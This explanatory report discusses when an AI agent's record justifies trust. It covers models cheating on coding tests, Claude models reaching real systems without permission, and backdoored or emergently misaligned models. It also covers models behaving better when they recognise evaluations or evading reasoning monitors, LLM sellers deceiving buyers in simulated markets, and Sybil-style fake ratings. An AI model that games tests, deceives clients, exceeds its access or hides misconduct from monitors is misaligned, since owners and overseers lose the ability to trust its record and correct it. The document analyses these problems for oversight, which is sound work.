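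Cheating rates differ greatly between models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. The developer is a poor predictor of a model's rate, since two other Google models, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, cheated in 8.0 and 18.6 percent. Claude Opus 5.5, which never cheated in Vaid's 84 runs, cheated in 4.1 percent of Gray Swan's, according to a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

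Each of these rates is an average over the 25 scenarios. A model could average 4 percent by cheating every time in one scenario and never in the others, or by cheating in one of every 25 runs in each scenario. As with success rates, an owner needs the results for each scenario to tell which.

Serious misconduct can be concentrated in a narrow set of situations. After Anthropic found that Claude models had gained access to outside computer systems without permission, it searched about 481 million transcripts for similar cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that all four incidents identified occurred in cybersecurity tests built by the same partner. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the real internet.

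Four cases in 481 million transcripts don't give a meaningful failure rate, because most of those transcripts probably gave the model no chance to break into anything. The search also started from signs of internet access, so it wasn't designed to find other kinds of misconduct. Anthropic identifies two recurring faults: disregarding or misreading evidence that the internet was real, and a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. Neither fault would have shown up in a task with no harmful shortcut to its goal, however many times the model repeated the task.

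### The first real opportunity

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (2024) and *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025) that people can safely test an AI system only where its misconduct couldn't do serious harm. The system's first real chance to do serious harm therefore comes in a situation that its record doesn't contain. Its good conduct has to carry over to that situation on the first attempt, because if it doesn't, there may be no second attempt.

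Carlsmith is mainly concerned with AI systems that could seize power from people, but the same reasoning applies on a smaller scale. The software company can let the agent practise deleting accounts on a copy of the customer database, but the agent still hasn't had the chance to delete a real customer's account.

But a situation missing from the record isn't always relevant. A new cashier's record doesn't include a first evening alone with the till either, and most cashiers don't steal. If the agent can't tell the copy of the database from the real one, it has little reason to act differently, so the owner's remaining worry is whether it can tell. Carlsmith doesn't consider the problem hopeless. He wants researchers to study how conduct carries over between different safe situations, so they can better predict conduct in dangerous ones.

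The argument is also weaker when failures are survivable. A company can raise an agent's limit on unreviewed refunds from $50 to $500 and later to $5,000. Each step is a first opportunity of its kind, but the company can recover from a bad result and learn from it. Other companies may already have given the same underlying model similar powers, which provides some evidence too. Neither gradual steps nor other people's mishaps are an acceptable way to learn when the harm can't be undone.

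### The case for a stable character

There is good evidence that an AI's conduct depends on more than the details of each situation. If it didn't, a record of good conduct would be nearly useless for anything new. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't tell the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20 percent of a chosen set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none.

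The training examples taught a single bad habit, writing insecure code, but they also affected the model's advice and opinions. This effect depended on the stated purpose of the code. When the requests in the training examples explained that the insecure code was for a security class, the model's other answers stayed normal. Similarly, when MacDiarmid and colleagues told their model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still learned to cheat, but its conduct elsewhere didn't deteriorate in the same way. InternetUA mentions another Anthropic study, from August 2026, in which models that learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misconduct.

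These results suggest that a model's traits are linked, so good conduct in one situation should be some evidence of good conduct in another. But the links are loose, since Betley's model still answered most of the questions normally after the training. The researchers also made a version that misbehaved only when a message contained a certain phrase, and anyone who tested it without the phrase would have found little wrong. Training can therefore spread a trait widely or confine it to particular circumstances.

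Some developers try to make good traits carry over to new situations. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, relies more on explaining the reasons for good conduct than on separate rules. It gives the example of a rule that Claude should always recommend professional help when someone discusses their emotions, even when this wouldn't help them. Anthropic fears that a model trained on such a rule might learn more generally to put protecting itself ahead of the person's needs.

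Opus 5.5 refused to copy its teammates, as one would hope from this approach, but Anthropic also made Mythos 5, and neither result shows what the constitution contributed. Besides character, the constitution relies on firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases, and it asks Claude to put human oversight first because training may have left it with flawed values.

Human character also seems only loosely consistent. In the 1920s, the psychologists Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal. Children who were dishonest in one situation were only somewhat more likely to be dishonest in another. As with doctors and their cases, conduct observed in many different situations predicts conduct in a new one better than conduct observed many times in the same situation.

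The value of the coding agent's record therefore depends on how often an agent that would cheat without review would also cheat when its work is reviewed. Suppose one agent in five would cheat often if nobody checked its work, the rest never cheat, and the engineer notices every cheat. If the bad agents cheat in 1 percent of reviewed tasks, only about 5 percent of them would complete 300 tasks without cheating. A clean record would then cut the chance that the coding agent is a bad one from 20 percent to about 1 percent. If they cheat in only one reviewed task in 10,000, about 97 percent of them would have a clean record, and the chance would still be between 19 and 20 percent.

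The owner can't tell from the 300 tasks which of these cases is closer to the truth. That requires comparing how the same models behave with and without review. A single cheat would be much more informative than a clean task, since under these assumptions it would identify a bad agent for certain. Real agents don't divide so neatly into good and bad, but the same concern appears in the headline of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. If the engineer had once caught the agent deleting an inconvenient test, the owner would have good reason to keep it away from refunds, even if its other 299 fixes were honest.

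## False records, strategic good behaviour and agents that change

On a marketplace, a good record brings in work, so whoever runs an agent has a reason to build one. They may also have a reason to fake a record, or to use a real one to cheat a client who relies on it. By contrast, nobody stood to gain from making the coding agent's 300 bug fixes look better than they were.

### What a cheat would lose

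Economists explain much honest dealing between strangers by what a cheat would lose. Suppose an agent's operator, the person or company that runs it and collects its fees, earns $1 from each honest job. The operator values each job at 95 percent of the one before, because later money is worth less and because the next job may never come. The income still ahead after the current job is then worth

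0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³ + … = 0.95 / (1 − 0.95) = $19

If cheating on the current job would bring in an extra $25 and put the agent out of business, an operator who cares only about money will cheat. The agent's record gives the client no assurance on that job, whether it contains 30 honest jobs or 3,000. Clients don't discover all cheating either, so the full condition for honesty is

gain from cheating ≤ chance of discovery × future income lost

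If clients discover half of all cheating, the $19 deters only cheats that gain less than $9.50.

A better record can change every term in this condition. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, treat reputation as capital that attracts business. More business gives the agent more future income to lose, but it also gives the agent more money to handle, and a cheat can take a share of that money. Cheating may also become less likely to be discovered. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, simulate a market in which buyers check a trusted seller's claims less closely. There, a misled customer is four to five times less likely to complain about a seller with the highest rating than about one with the lowest. They assumed that ratio rather than measuring it, but the direction is plausible.

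Even when an agent's work has a known end, a dishonest operator profits by imitating an honest one and cheating only near the end, as long as clients think there is even a small chance that it is honest by nature. Until it cheats, its record is the same as an honest operator's. If clients were sure the operator was dishonest, they would expect to be cheated on the last job, when it has no future income to lose. Honesty on the job before then couldn't earn any trust for the last one, and the argument repeats all the way back to the first job, so clients would never trust the agent. David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and separately Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, showed in 1982 how a little doubt changes this. They were studying established firms that fight off new competitors in order to seem tough, but the reasoning also applies to honesty.

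A long record can also weaken the incentive to do good work. In Bengt Holmström's model, managers work hard while employers are still learning how able they are, and slacken once employers have made up their minds. Similarly, one bad rating barely moves the average of a long record, so an agent's operator has little reason to take care over any particular job.

### Cheating on a large job or before leaving

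An operator can keep an agent honest on small jobs and wait for one large enough to be worth losing the agent's good record. For example, an agent might complete 200 translations at $10 each, then accept $10,000 for a bigger job and deliver nothing. Every entry in its record was true, and the operator earned $2,000 while building it. A client who looked for past jobs of similar value would have found none.

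A seller who is about to leave a market has no future income there to protect, so even a small gain can make cheating worthwhile. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2010 study by Luís Cabral and Ali Hortaçsu, which found that eBay sellers' negative feedback rose by 44 percent before they left the site. Some of those sellers may have cheated because they planned to leave, while others may have left because their business was already failing. Buyers had little warning in either case. An operator who plans to shut an agent down next week has almost nothing to lose by having it cheat, however good its record is.

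### Whether language models behave this way

Lei and colleagues tested whether AI sellers exploit such weaknesses without being told to. Ten sellers and ten buyers, all running OpenAI's GPT-4o, traded for ten rounds, and the researchers repeated this five times. A good product cost $4 to make and sold for $8. A poor one cost $2 and sold for $3, but a seller could pass it off as good for a $6 profit. The researchers interviewed the sellers about their plans each round.

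When asked about leaving the market, every seller chose the dishonest option. They were told to imagine that this was the final round and their reputation was about to disappear, then to choose between selling low quality for profit and staying honest. They had already been instructed that profit was their sole objective. On another question, 23 percent gave answers that the researchers count as intent to exploit differences in value. But they were only asked whether they would cut prices to gain a high reputation quickly, "potentially to leverage it later", which an honest new business might also do.

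The sellers behaved better than those answers suggest. In the market with ratings alone, only about 13 percent of sales were poor products sold as good, even though cheating was more profitable in every round because everything sold regardless of the seller's ratings. Deception came up more often in the sellers' written reasoning in the last three rounds, though.

Models newer than GPT-4o also cheat. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) used GPT-5.1 in a market for services that buyers can't judge, such as car repairs. Four sellers competed for four buyers, each with either a small problem or a big one. A seller could give a buyer with a big problem the cheap repair, which wouldn't fix it, and charge for the expensive one. Over 16 rounds, sellers almost always intended to do this, even when the researchers gave them no objective. They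 cheated steadily from the start, which doesn't fit an agent building a good record to exploit later.

In half of these markets, buyers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before. Being recognisable lowered intended cheating by about 6 percentage points among sellers with no stated objective, but made almost no difference among those told to maximise their own payoff. Buyers mostly chose by price and kept returning to sellers who cheated them, so sellers risked little future income by cheating. In the markets with openly self-interested sellers, the four buyers together earned $160 when they couldn't recognise sellers and $55 when they could. They would have earned $102 by staying out of the market.

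One sentence in the instructions had a much larger effect than reputation. Cheating nearly disappeared when Erlei and Meub told sellers that their only objective was to maximise the total payoff of both sides. The models may have treated overcharging as a legal move in a game, since the instructions called the two sides "Player A" and "Player B" and told the model to find a strategy. A refund agent that deals with named customers might behave differently.

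Instructions don't always work, however. In the simulation by Yang and colleagues, language models acted as merchants and wrote their own product listings. Even when told to be honest, they invented product features in 63 to 80 percent of cases under competition, depending on the model. They did so much less when a lower rating reduced their sales, but only if a short note after each drop in rating prompted them to reconsider what might have caused it. Explaining the rating rule in advance did not produce the same self-correction. These models seem to respond to lost income once something draws their attention to it, which is weaker than the constant calculation economists assume.

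*Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) extends the evidence to more recent models. Five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, bargained over a price, and all scored below the midpoint of an honesty scale when they knew something the other side didn't. In one case, a seller running Opus 4.7 overstated its lowest acceptable price by about $1. People bluff like this too, and a bluff about price is less serious than selling a repair that won't work.

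So language models will cheat for gain in simulated markets, but there is little evidence that they build up a long record of good behaviour in order to cheat later. A client of a marketplace agent still has to worry about this, because the agent's operator can plan it. The agent can do 200 translations in good faith, and the operator can then change its instructions or keep the client's $10,000. The software company's owner has less to fear, because the owner is the operator and the coding agent keeps none of the money it handles.

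### Good behaviour in tests

An agent may behave better when it recognises a test, even if it gains nothing by doing so. In 2025, Bronson Schoen and colleagues, from the safety lab Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied covert actions by AI models, such as withholding relevant information. Models that reasoned about being in a test took fewer covert actions, and the researchers found evidence that this awareness was part of the cause.

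OpenAI uses the term "metagaming" for reasoning about oversight or grading that lies outside the task. OpenAI notes that metagaming is not harmful in itself, but that a model needs it to get around monitoring, and that it may stop appearing in a model's written reasoning. So if an agent's written reasoning doesn't mention a test, its owner can't be sure that the agent didn't notice one.

After its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI built a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, did so in 48 percent of cases and that GPT-6 Astra never did. But a revision of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's safety report on the model, cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. The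 AI news publication Transformer quotes Apollo's view that the model recognised evaluations so often that low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence" about its alignment.

The trend seems to have continued in the next version. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published that November. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

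An agent that believes it is being tested doesn't always behave better. Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real target partly because it had convinced itself that the target was simulated. An owner who tests a refund agent on invented customers could therefore see better or worse conduct than real customers will get. To avoid this problem, the owner could check a random tenth of real refund requests a day after the agent decides them. The agent may know that checks happen, but it can't tell from a request whether the owner will check it.

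### False ratings for less than a cent

Some agents have ratings for work that nobody can show they did. Xiong and colleagues searched the ERC-8004 registries for Sybil attacks, in which one person uses many false identities to create or destroy a reputation. The registries ban owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can get around the ban by opening a new blockchain address and sending it a little money for fees.

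The researchers traced each reviewer's address back to whoever first sent it money, and flagged reviewers whose first payment came from the same source.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no other ratings | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
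| Median cost of giving one rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Shared funding is a reason for suspicion but doesn't prove faking, because a currency exchange or a platform may send the first payment to thousands of unrelated customers. Xiong and colleagues left out funders that were programs on the blockchain, but an exchange can also pay from an ordinary address. Other evidence makes large-scale faking likely. Groups of linked reviewers moved from agent to agent giving the same scores with the same tags, and on Base one reviewer rated a single agent 1,181 times. At least 98.7 percent of the ratings on each blockchain came with no proof of payment and no link to a task. On Base, only 6.2 percent of reviewers had ever made a payment of the kind that clients there use to pay agents.

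The plain average makes faking easier still. To move an average of n ratings from m to a target t with one more rating, an attacker needs to enter

(n + 1) × t − n × m

An agent with 200 ratings and an average of 95.1 would drop to 0 after one rating of −19,020, which the registry accepts. If the registry allowed only values from 0 to 100, an attacker who wanted to raise the average would need several ratings of 100:

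n × (t − m) / (100 − t)

An agent with ten ratings averaging 80 would need ten more ratings, all of 100, to raise its average to 90, which would cost about 3 cents in total on Base. The median agent in the study needed only one.

For agents that also had other ratings, the flagged ones raised the score by a median of 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by a median of 9 on BNB Smart Chain. A client who avoids every agent with a suspiciously high score could therefore still overlook an honest one whose score someone else has damaged. Xiong and colleagues did not examine whether false ratings cost anyone money. The sums were small at the time, with the median agent on Base having received 70 cents in payments, though that was still 259 times the median cost of a rating there.

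### Making lies expensive

Xiong and colleagues suggest that a registry use the median rating instead of the average, so that an attacker would have to control about half of an agent's ratings to set its score. They also suggest limiting how much any one source of funding can influence a score, and accepting only ratings that refer to a real payment.

Proof of payment alone isn't enough, because a fraudster can pay their own agent from another address and lose only the fee. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by rating agents separately for each buyer, starting from the providers that buyer already pays. Suppose you buy weather data from one provider, and another customer of that provider also pays a translation agent. The agent then gets some credit in your ranking, limited by what you and the other customer each spent on weather data. To earn that credit, a fraudster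 would have to spend real money with the weather provider.

The researchers tested this on 66 million payments, worth $6.1 million, to AI agents and similar services. Pushing a fake provider up a buyer's ranking cost an amount equal to about 20 percent of that buyer's total spending, compared with 0.9 percent under a common method that counts shared customers. The best version ranked the buyer's next new provider first for 23.6 percent of buyers. The ranking can therefore predict what buyers choose, but buyers can choose badly, and a payment isn't evidence that the work was good. The method also can't rate a new agent that has no customers in common with the buyer.

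A deposit adds to what a cheat would lose. In a second version of the GPT-4o market, a seller could back a claim of good quality with $8, which a buyer could win by proving the claim false. A challenge cost the buyer $1. A cheating seller made $6 if nobody challenged the claim and lost $2 if someone did, for an average profit of

6 − 8 × chance of a challenge

An honest sale of a good product made $4, so honesty earned more once buyers challenged over a quarter of false claims. Lei and colleagues found that poor products sold as good fell from about 13 to 3 percent of sales. But the deposit was optional, and it made little difference in a variant where sellers had read about a price war.

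For the operator who could gain $25 by cheating, a deposit changes the condition to

gain from cheating ≤ chance of discovery × (future income lost + deposit)

If clients always discover cheating, a $6 deposit is enough. If they discover half of it, the deposit has to be $31, more than the gain from cheating. Someone also has to decide when the operator should forfeit the deposit. That is easy if a product is visibly worse than its description, but harder if a customer says an agent should have believed their story about a hospital stay. Gatta and colleagues add that a large deposit makes honest work more expensive, which may lead an operator to put less effort into the work.

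A market can limit how much anyone loses to fraud instead of deterring it. In *AgentValve*, each participant decides how much money to risk on each of the others, and a payment goes through only along a chain of participants with enough unused trust. If two honest participants each trust a fraudster with $10, they can have at most $20 at risk at any time, however many false identities the fraudster creates, because all the identities share that limit. A complaint about a payment permanently uses up the trust that backed that payment.

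Processing a payment this way costs between 4 and 21 cents. Ramji and colleagues found a median payment of 1 cent in their data, so the protection would often cost several times as much as the purchase. It would be cheap for a $10,000 job, but it covers only the money paid to the agent. An agent that deletes a customer database could cause a loss far greater than its fee.

### Dropping a bad name

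These remedies are less effective if a cheat can start again under another name. The operator with $19 of future income loses all of it only if the agent never recovers. Suppose a new name wins back the old level of business after five jobs' worth of lost income. The loss is then

19 × (1 − 0.95⁵) = $4.30

and cheating for an extra $5 becomes worthwhile. In a more careful market, where recovery takes 20 jobs, the loss rises to $12.19, which is still well short of $19.

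Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick analysed this problem in 2001, when websites had begun to let people trade under invented names. If names are free, clients can protect themselves only by distrusting every newcomer, which puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage until they have proved themselves. An entry fee discourages people from switching names but keeps out those who can't afford it. Friedman and Resnick preferred a free name that each person can get only once. For AI agents, this would mean tying the name to a person or company that can't easily be replaced. In the GPT-4o market, 63 percent of sellers chose a new identity when they were told in a question that fraud had ruined their ratings.

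### The same name on a different agent

The fifth premise of the argument for extending trust is that the same agent that earned the record would do the new task. This can be false even if nobody is cheating, because an operator can replace everything about an agent except its name. How much of the record should be reset depends on what changed.

| Change | What the old record still supports | What needs new evidence |
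|---|---|---|
| Underlying model | A rough starting estimate | Competence and conduct on all important tasks |
| Instructions | Tasks that the change doesn't affect | Affected tasks, and conduct if goals or deadlines changed |
| Tools or access | Tasks that don't involve the new tools | Conduct with the new access |
| Stored memory | Work done with similar memory | A sample of tasks after large additions |
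| Reasoning setting | Results at the old setting | Competence at the new one |
| Operator | Competence, if the agent is otherwise the same | Conduct, since the new operator may have different aims |
| Name only | Everything, including the failures | Nothing |

A small edit to an agent's instructions can change its behaviour considerably. Vaid's agents cheated far more often when told that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. An owner who now tells a refund agent to close every request within an hour should therefore check its conduct again, even though the refund policy is the same.

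Clients can easily miss a change of operator on a registry where names are for sale. Someone planning one large fraud can buy a good reputation instead of earning it. But many transfers are innocent. Xiong and colleagues describe a platform that registered 6,975 agents and transferred 6,909 of their identity tokens to different addresses, apparently to distribute them to its users. Clients could reasonably ask for a new deposit after a sale without assuming that the buyer is a fraud.

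A model update can improve some of an agent's behaviour and make other behaviour worse. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. But in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions, but a company that built its own agent on the same model wouldn't have those instructions. Its refund agent might have a long record of reporting missing receipts and then do so less often after the update.

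Some regressions do not reflect a loss of ability. In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. The share of its answers to programming problems that ran without editing fell from 52 to 10 percent, largely because the June version put formatting marks around its code. A person would have deleted the marks, but a program that ran the answers automatically would have failed.

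A developer's checks can also miss a change in an agent's behaviour. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it flatter users excessively, and withdrew it within days. The company's pre-release test results had looked good, but none of the tests specifically measured flattery.

An owner can often avoid surprise updates by choosing a dated version of a model, which the provider doesn't change. Erlei and Meub used one for their repeated markets. But providers eventually retire old versions, and newer ones are usually more capable, so most owners will switch at some point. Before switching, the owner of the coding agent can run the new version on the 300 old bug reports and compare its fixes with the ones the engineer approved. This is a fair test of competence at fixing bugs, provided the agent can't look up the old fixes, but a weaker test of conduct, because the new model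 may recognise the exercise as a test.

Frequent updates also limit how long a record can get. OpenAI published its safety reports on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days apart. An agent that did four tasks a day and switched models every 75 days would complete 300 tasks on each version. Even with no serious errors, that record would be too short to show that the current version's failure rate is much below 1 percent.

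## How to divide trust by domain and by stakes

A single score for an agent uses every result in its record but hides differences between kinds of work. Scoring each kind separately shows those differences but bases each score on fewer results, which matters when the whole record is only a few hundred tasks long. A third option, partial pooling, estimates an agent's reliability at one kind of work from its results there and, with less weight, from its results on other kinds.

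### One score or many

*AgentAudit* (Nag, Sachita and colleagues, 2026) combines ten scores for parts of an agent's work, such as planning, choosing tools and resisting attacks, into a Composite Trust Score from 0 to 100. Security has a weight of 8 percent, so an agent with 0 for security and 100 for everything else would average 92. To keep the average from hiding such a severe failure, the paper caps the total at 30 if an agent scores below 30 on security, on reporting its tools' results faithfully or on keeping to the expected steps. But the cap doesn't cover the alignment score, which rates how an agent reasons about harmful requests, so an agent with 0 for alignment could still get 90 overall.

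A cap can only deal with failures that somebody measured. The coding agent has no refund results, so its overall score would be the same whether it was good or terrible at refunds.

The shared-memory system by Jlassi and colleagues does the opposite, scoring each agent separately in each domain. Each score starts at a neutral 0.5, and the system never falls back on the agent's average across domains. This is partly to stop an agent with a great reputation in one field from overruling a specialist in another, and partly to limit how much trust a hijacked or false identity can accumulate.

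The system uses these scores to help settle disagreements between agents about facts in their shared memory. On a set of artificial disagreements, replacing every score with 0.5 lowered the share the system settled from 58 to 33 percent, and its accuracy on those it settled from 69 to 63 percent. The scores evidently helped there, but Jlassi and colleagues didn't compare separate scores with pooled ones.

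A starting score of 0.5 also implies that the agent is equally likely to succeed or fail, which is less neutral than it sounds. It is pessimistic if most agents get 90 percent of refunds right, but it would be generous for the freelance projects mentioned earlier, where the best agent matched professionals only 15.8 percent of the time.

*AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes a separate "reputation card" for each kind of work. Each entry on a card includes the result, the date, any later dispute and how strictly someone checked the work. In the paper's example, a client needs a security audit of a program that handles $10 million. One agent has done 500 debugging tasks with 92 percent success, checked by automated tests, and ten security audits checked only by scanners. The other has done 50 debugging tasks and 30 security audits, and expert reviewers judged 85 percent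 of its audits successful. An overall score would probably favour the first agent, but the cards favour the second because debugging doesn't count towards security work and an expert's verdict counts for more than a scanner's.

The second agent seems the better choice, although after 30 audits its true success rate could still be anywhere from about 68 to 94 percent. The framework is still only a design. It needs numbers to weigh a scanner's verdict against an expert's, and so far Chishti and colleagues have only a ranking. One possible measure is the share of serious errors that each kind of check catches, which an owner can estimate by planting known errors.

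In *Earned Autonomy*, Schachter, a game developer, describes building a trust system for office agents that began with one score per agent. Agents that had earned trust on routine tasks then carried out new and risky ones without asking, so Schachter switched to a separate score for each category of task.

But keeping an agent's record in each domain strictly separate hides bad news as well as good. If an agent deleted an inconvenient test while debugging, its record for security audits wouldn't show that, though an audit client would surely want to know. It makes sense to keep competence scores separate but share any record of misconduct across every domain.

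### Partial pooling

Suppose the coding agent handles five refunds under review and gets four right. Strict separation puts its success rate at 80 percent, which is a lot to conclude from one mistake. Partial pooling starts from the rate the owner expected and moves towards the new results as they accumulate:

estimated success rate = (k × m + s) / (k + n)

Here m is the success rate that the agent's work in other domains leads the owner to expect, n is the number of new tasks and s is the number of successes among them. The weight k is the number of new tasks that the expectation is worth. This is the Beta update again, with k × m imaginary successes and k × (1 − m) imaginary failures. If m is 0.95, the estimates are:

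| k | Before any refunds | After 4 successes in 5 | After 40 successes in 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| 50 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.88 |

When k is 0, the agent's other work doesn't affect the estimate. When k is 50, 1 mistake in 5 refunds hardly changes it, but 10 mistakes in 50 lower it noticeably.

If agents that fix 99 percent of bugs typically get 90 percent of refunds right, m for such an agent is 0.90, not 0.99. To estimate m, the owner needs results from other agents that have done both jobs, or at least an informed guess about how much harder refunds are.

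The right value of k depends on how much agents with the same m differ at the new work. If they all end up close to 95 percent, the expectation deserves a lot of weight. If they range from 70 to 100 percent, it deserves little. When agents' true success rates follow a Beta distribution, the usual choice for this kind of problem,

k = m × (1 − m) / V − 1

where V is the variance of those true rates at the new work. With m at 0.95, a standard deviation of 3 percentage points gives a k of about 52, and one of 10 points gives a k of about 4.

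Nobody can observe true rates, so the owner has to subtract the part of the measured variance that comes from luck. Suppose 20 agents each handle 100 refunds, with an expected rate of 95 percent, and their results have a standard deviation of 5 points (a variance of 0.0025). Luck contributes roughly 0.95 × 0.05 / 100 = 0.000475, which leaves a variance of 0.002025 and a k of about 22. If all 20 agents run on the same model, they will probably differ less than agents in general, which would make the calculated k too large for an agent on another model.

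An owner with only one agent can't do this calculation, but can look at how much the agent's results vary across the kinds of work it already does. If the agent gets 99 percent of bug fixes right but only 80 percent of migrations, k should be small.

A small k isn't always cautious, however. With m at 0.95 and k at 50, the agent needs just over 200 refunds without an error before its estimated failure rate falls below 1 percent. With k at 4, it needs only 17. A small k implies that agents differ widely, so even a short run without errors suggests that this agent is one of the reliable ones. That conclusion depends heavily on the assumed Beta distribution, for which the owner may have little evidence. When a mistake would be expensive, it is safer to also apply the rule of three, which requires about 300 refunds without an error.

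Partial pooling also works much better for competence than for conduct, because an agent's honesty under review is weak evidence that it will work honestly without review. No choice of k fixes that.

### How fine the domains should be

With partial pooling, the owner still has to decide what counts as a domain. A domain as broad as "programming" hides the difference between bug fixes and migrations, while a very narrow one has hardly any results.

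Schachter's system recognises patterns as narrow as a monthly invoice from the same vendor for a similar amount. After three approvals, it treats these invoices as routine and halves the stakes it assigns to them. Three successes alone show only that the failure rate is below about 63 percent, so most of the confidence has to come from other evidence, such as the agent's record with invoices in general. A fraudster could also exploit the rule by sending three genuine invoices and then a false one for a similar amount.

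An owner can test whether a finer division is worthwhile by using the first half of the record to forecast the second. If separate rates for bug fixes and migrations give better forecasts than a single rate, the owner should keep them separate. The test works only if the record contains some failures, so it wouldn't help with the coding agent's clean record.

People can also game the labels. An operator who wants a record in legal work can have an agent correct typos in contracts and label each correction a legal task. Labels based on logs of what the agent did are harder to manipulate than labels that the operator or a friendly client enters.

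There are several ways to decide which tasks belong together:

| Divide by | What counts as similar to a refund | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Other billing and customer service | One subject can include both easy and very hard tasks |
| Skill demanded | Other work that involves judging a customer's honesty | Someone has to rate what each task demands |
| Tools used | Other work done through the payment system | The same tool can serve easy and hard tasks |
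| Possible harm | Other work that could lose as much money | It groups tasks that have no skills in common |

Subject is the easiest to record, but the skills a task demands are probably a better guide to whether the agent will succeed, as in the earlier example of predicting results from demand ratings. Tools and possible harm help an owner judge how bad a failure could be, but they are poor predictors of success. An owner could therefore estimate success by subject or skill and set limits by tools and harm. Dividing the record by all four at once would leave too few results in each group. Five subjects, five skills, four sets of tools and three levels of harm make 300 combinations, and the coding agent's record has only 300 tasks.

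IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's technology and media regulator, describes how the software company Dayos divides trust by potential harm. Dayos scored each type of request to its own IT help desk by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles the lowest-risk tier alone, about 60 percent of requests, and a reviewer checks a sample every two weeks. For the middle tier, 30 percent of requests, an engineer must approve what the agent proposes. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10 percent, which includes security changes.

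Dayos puts password resets and access requests in the lowest tier because it considers them fully reversible, which seems too optimistic. The company can cancel a password that the agent gave to an impostor, but it can't take back any information the impostor has already read.

A task that looks harmless can also lead to a harmful action. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber intelligence agency, described an agent that removed another customer from a waiting list to do what its user had asked. The user hadn't approved this, and the agent couldn't reverse it. An owner who classifies whole tasks by harm will miss such cases. It is safer to limit specific actions, so that removing someone from a list needs approval whatever the task.

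### When to skip a review

Once the owner has estimated how often the agent fails, the remaining question is whether review is worth its cost. The simplest rule is to skip it only if

probability of failure × loss from a failure < cost of a review

If a review costs $20 and a failure would lose $2,000, skipping the review makes financial sense only if the failure rate is below 20 / 2,000, or 1 percent. If a failure would lose $200,000, the rate has to be below 0.01 percent. By the rule of three, the owner would need about 300 tasks without a failure to justify skipping review in the first case and about 30,000 in the second. For a $50 refund, any failure rate below 40 percent would be low enough.

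The rule assumes that a review catches every error. If it catches only a fraction d of them, the condition becomes

d × probability of failure × loss from a failure < cost of a review

When reviewers catch half the errors, the limits double to 2 percent and 0.02 percent. The reviews are worth less, even though the agent is no safer. If $200,000 is at stake, the owner should look for a better reviewer before giving up on review.

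An agent's success can make its reviewers worse. IMDA warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system too much, especially when it has been reliable. It suggests tracking how often reviewers reject an agent's decisions and how quickly they respond, since few rejections and fast responses may mean they are approving everything. But an excellent agent would also get few rejections. To tell the difference, an owner can add some decisions known to be wrong and count how many the reviewers catch.

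An average loss isn't the right measure if a single failure could ruin the company. A 0.01 percent chance of losing $200,000 costs $20 on average, but a company with $150,000 in the bank might reasonably pay much more than that to avoid it. Early reviews not only catch errors but also show the owner how often the agent fails, which is a good reason to review the first few hundred $50 refunds even though under the rule the owner would skip them.

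The owner may also be able to do without the agent. Tomašev and colleagues note that the cost of close monitoring can make it cheaper to have people do high-stakes work. If reviewing the agent's decision on a refund takes as long as making that decision, the agent saves no time.

Chishti and colleagues' example shows why the best agent available may still need review. If the agent chosen for the $10 million program fails 15 percent of its audits, and a failed audit could lose the whole amount, the average loss is $1.5 million, so even a very expensive second audit would be worth paying for.

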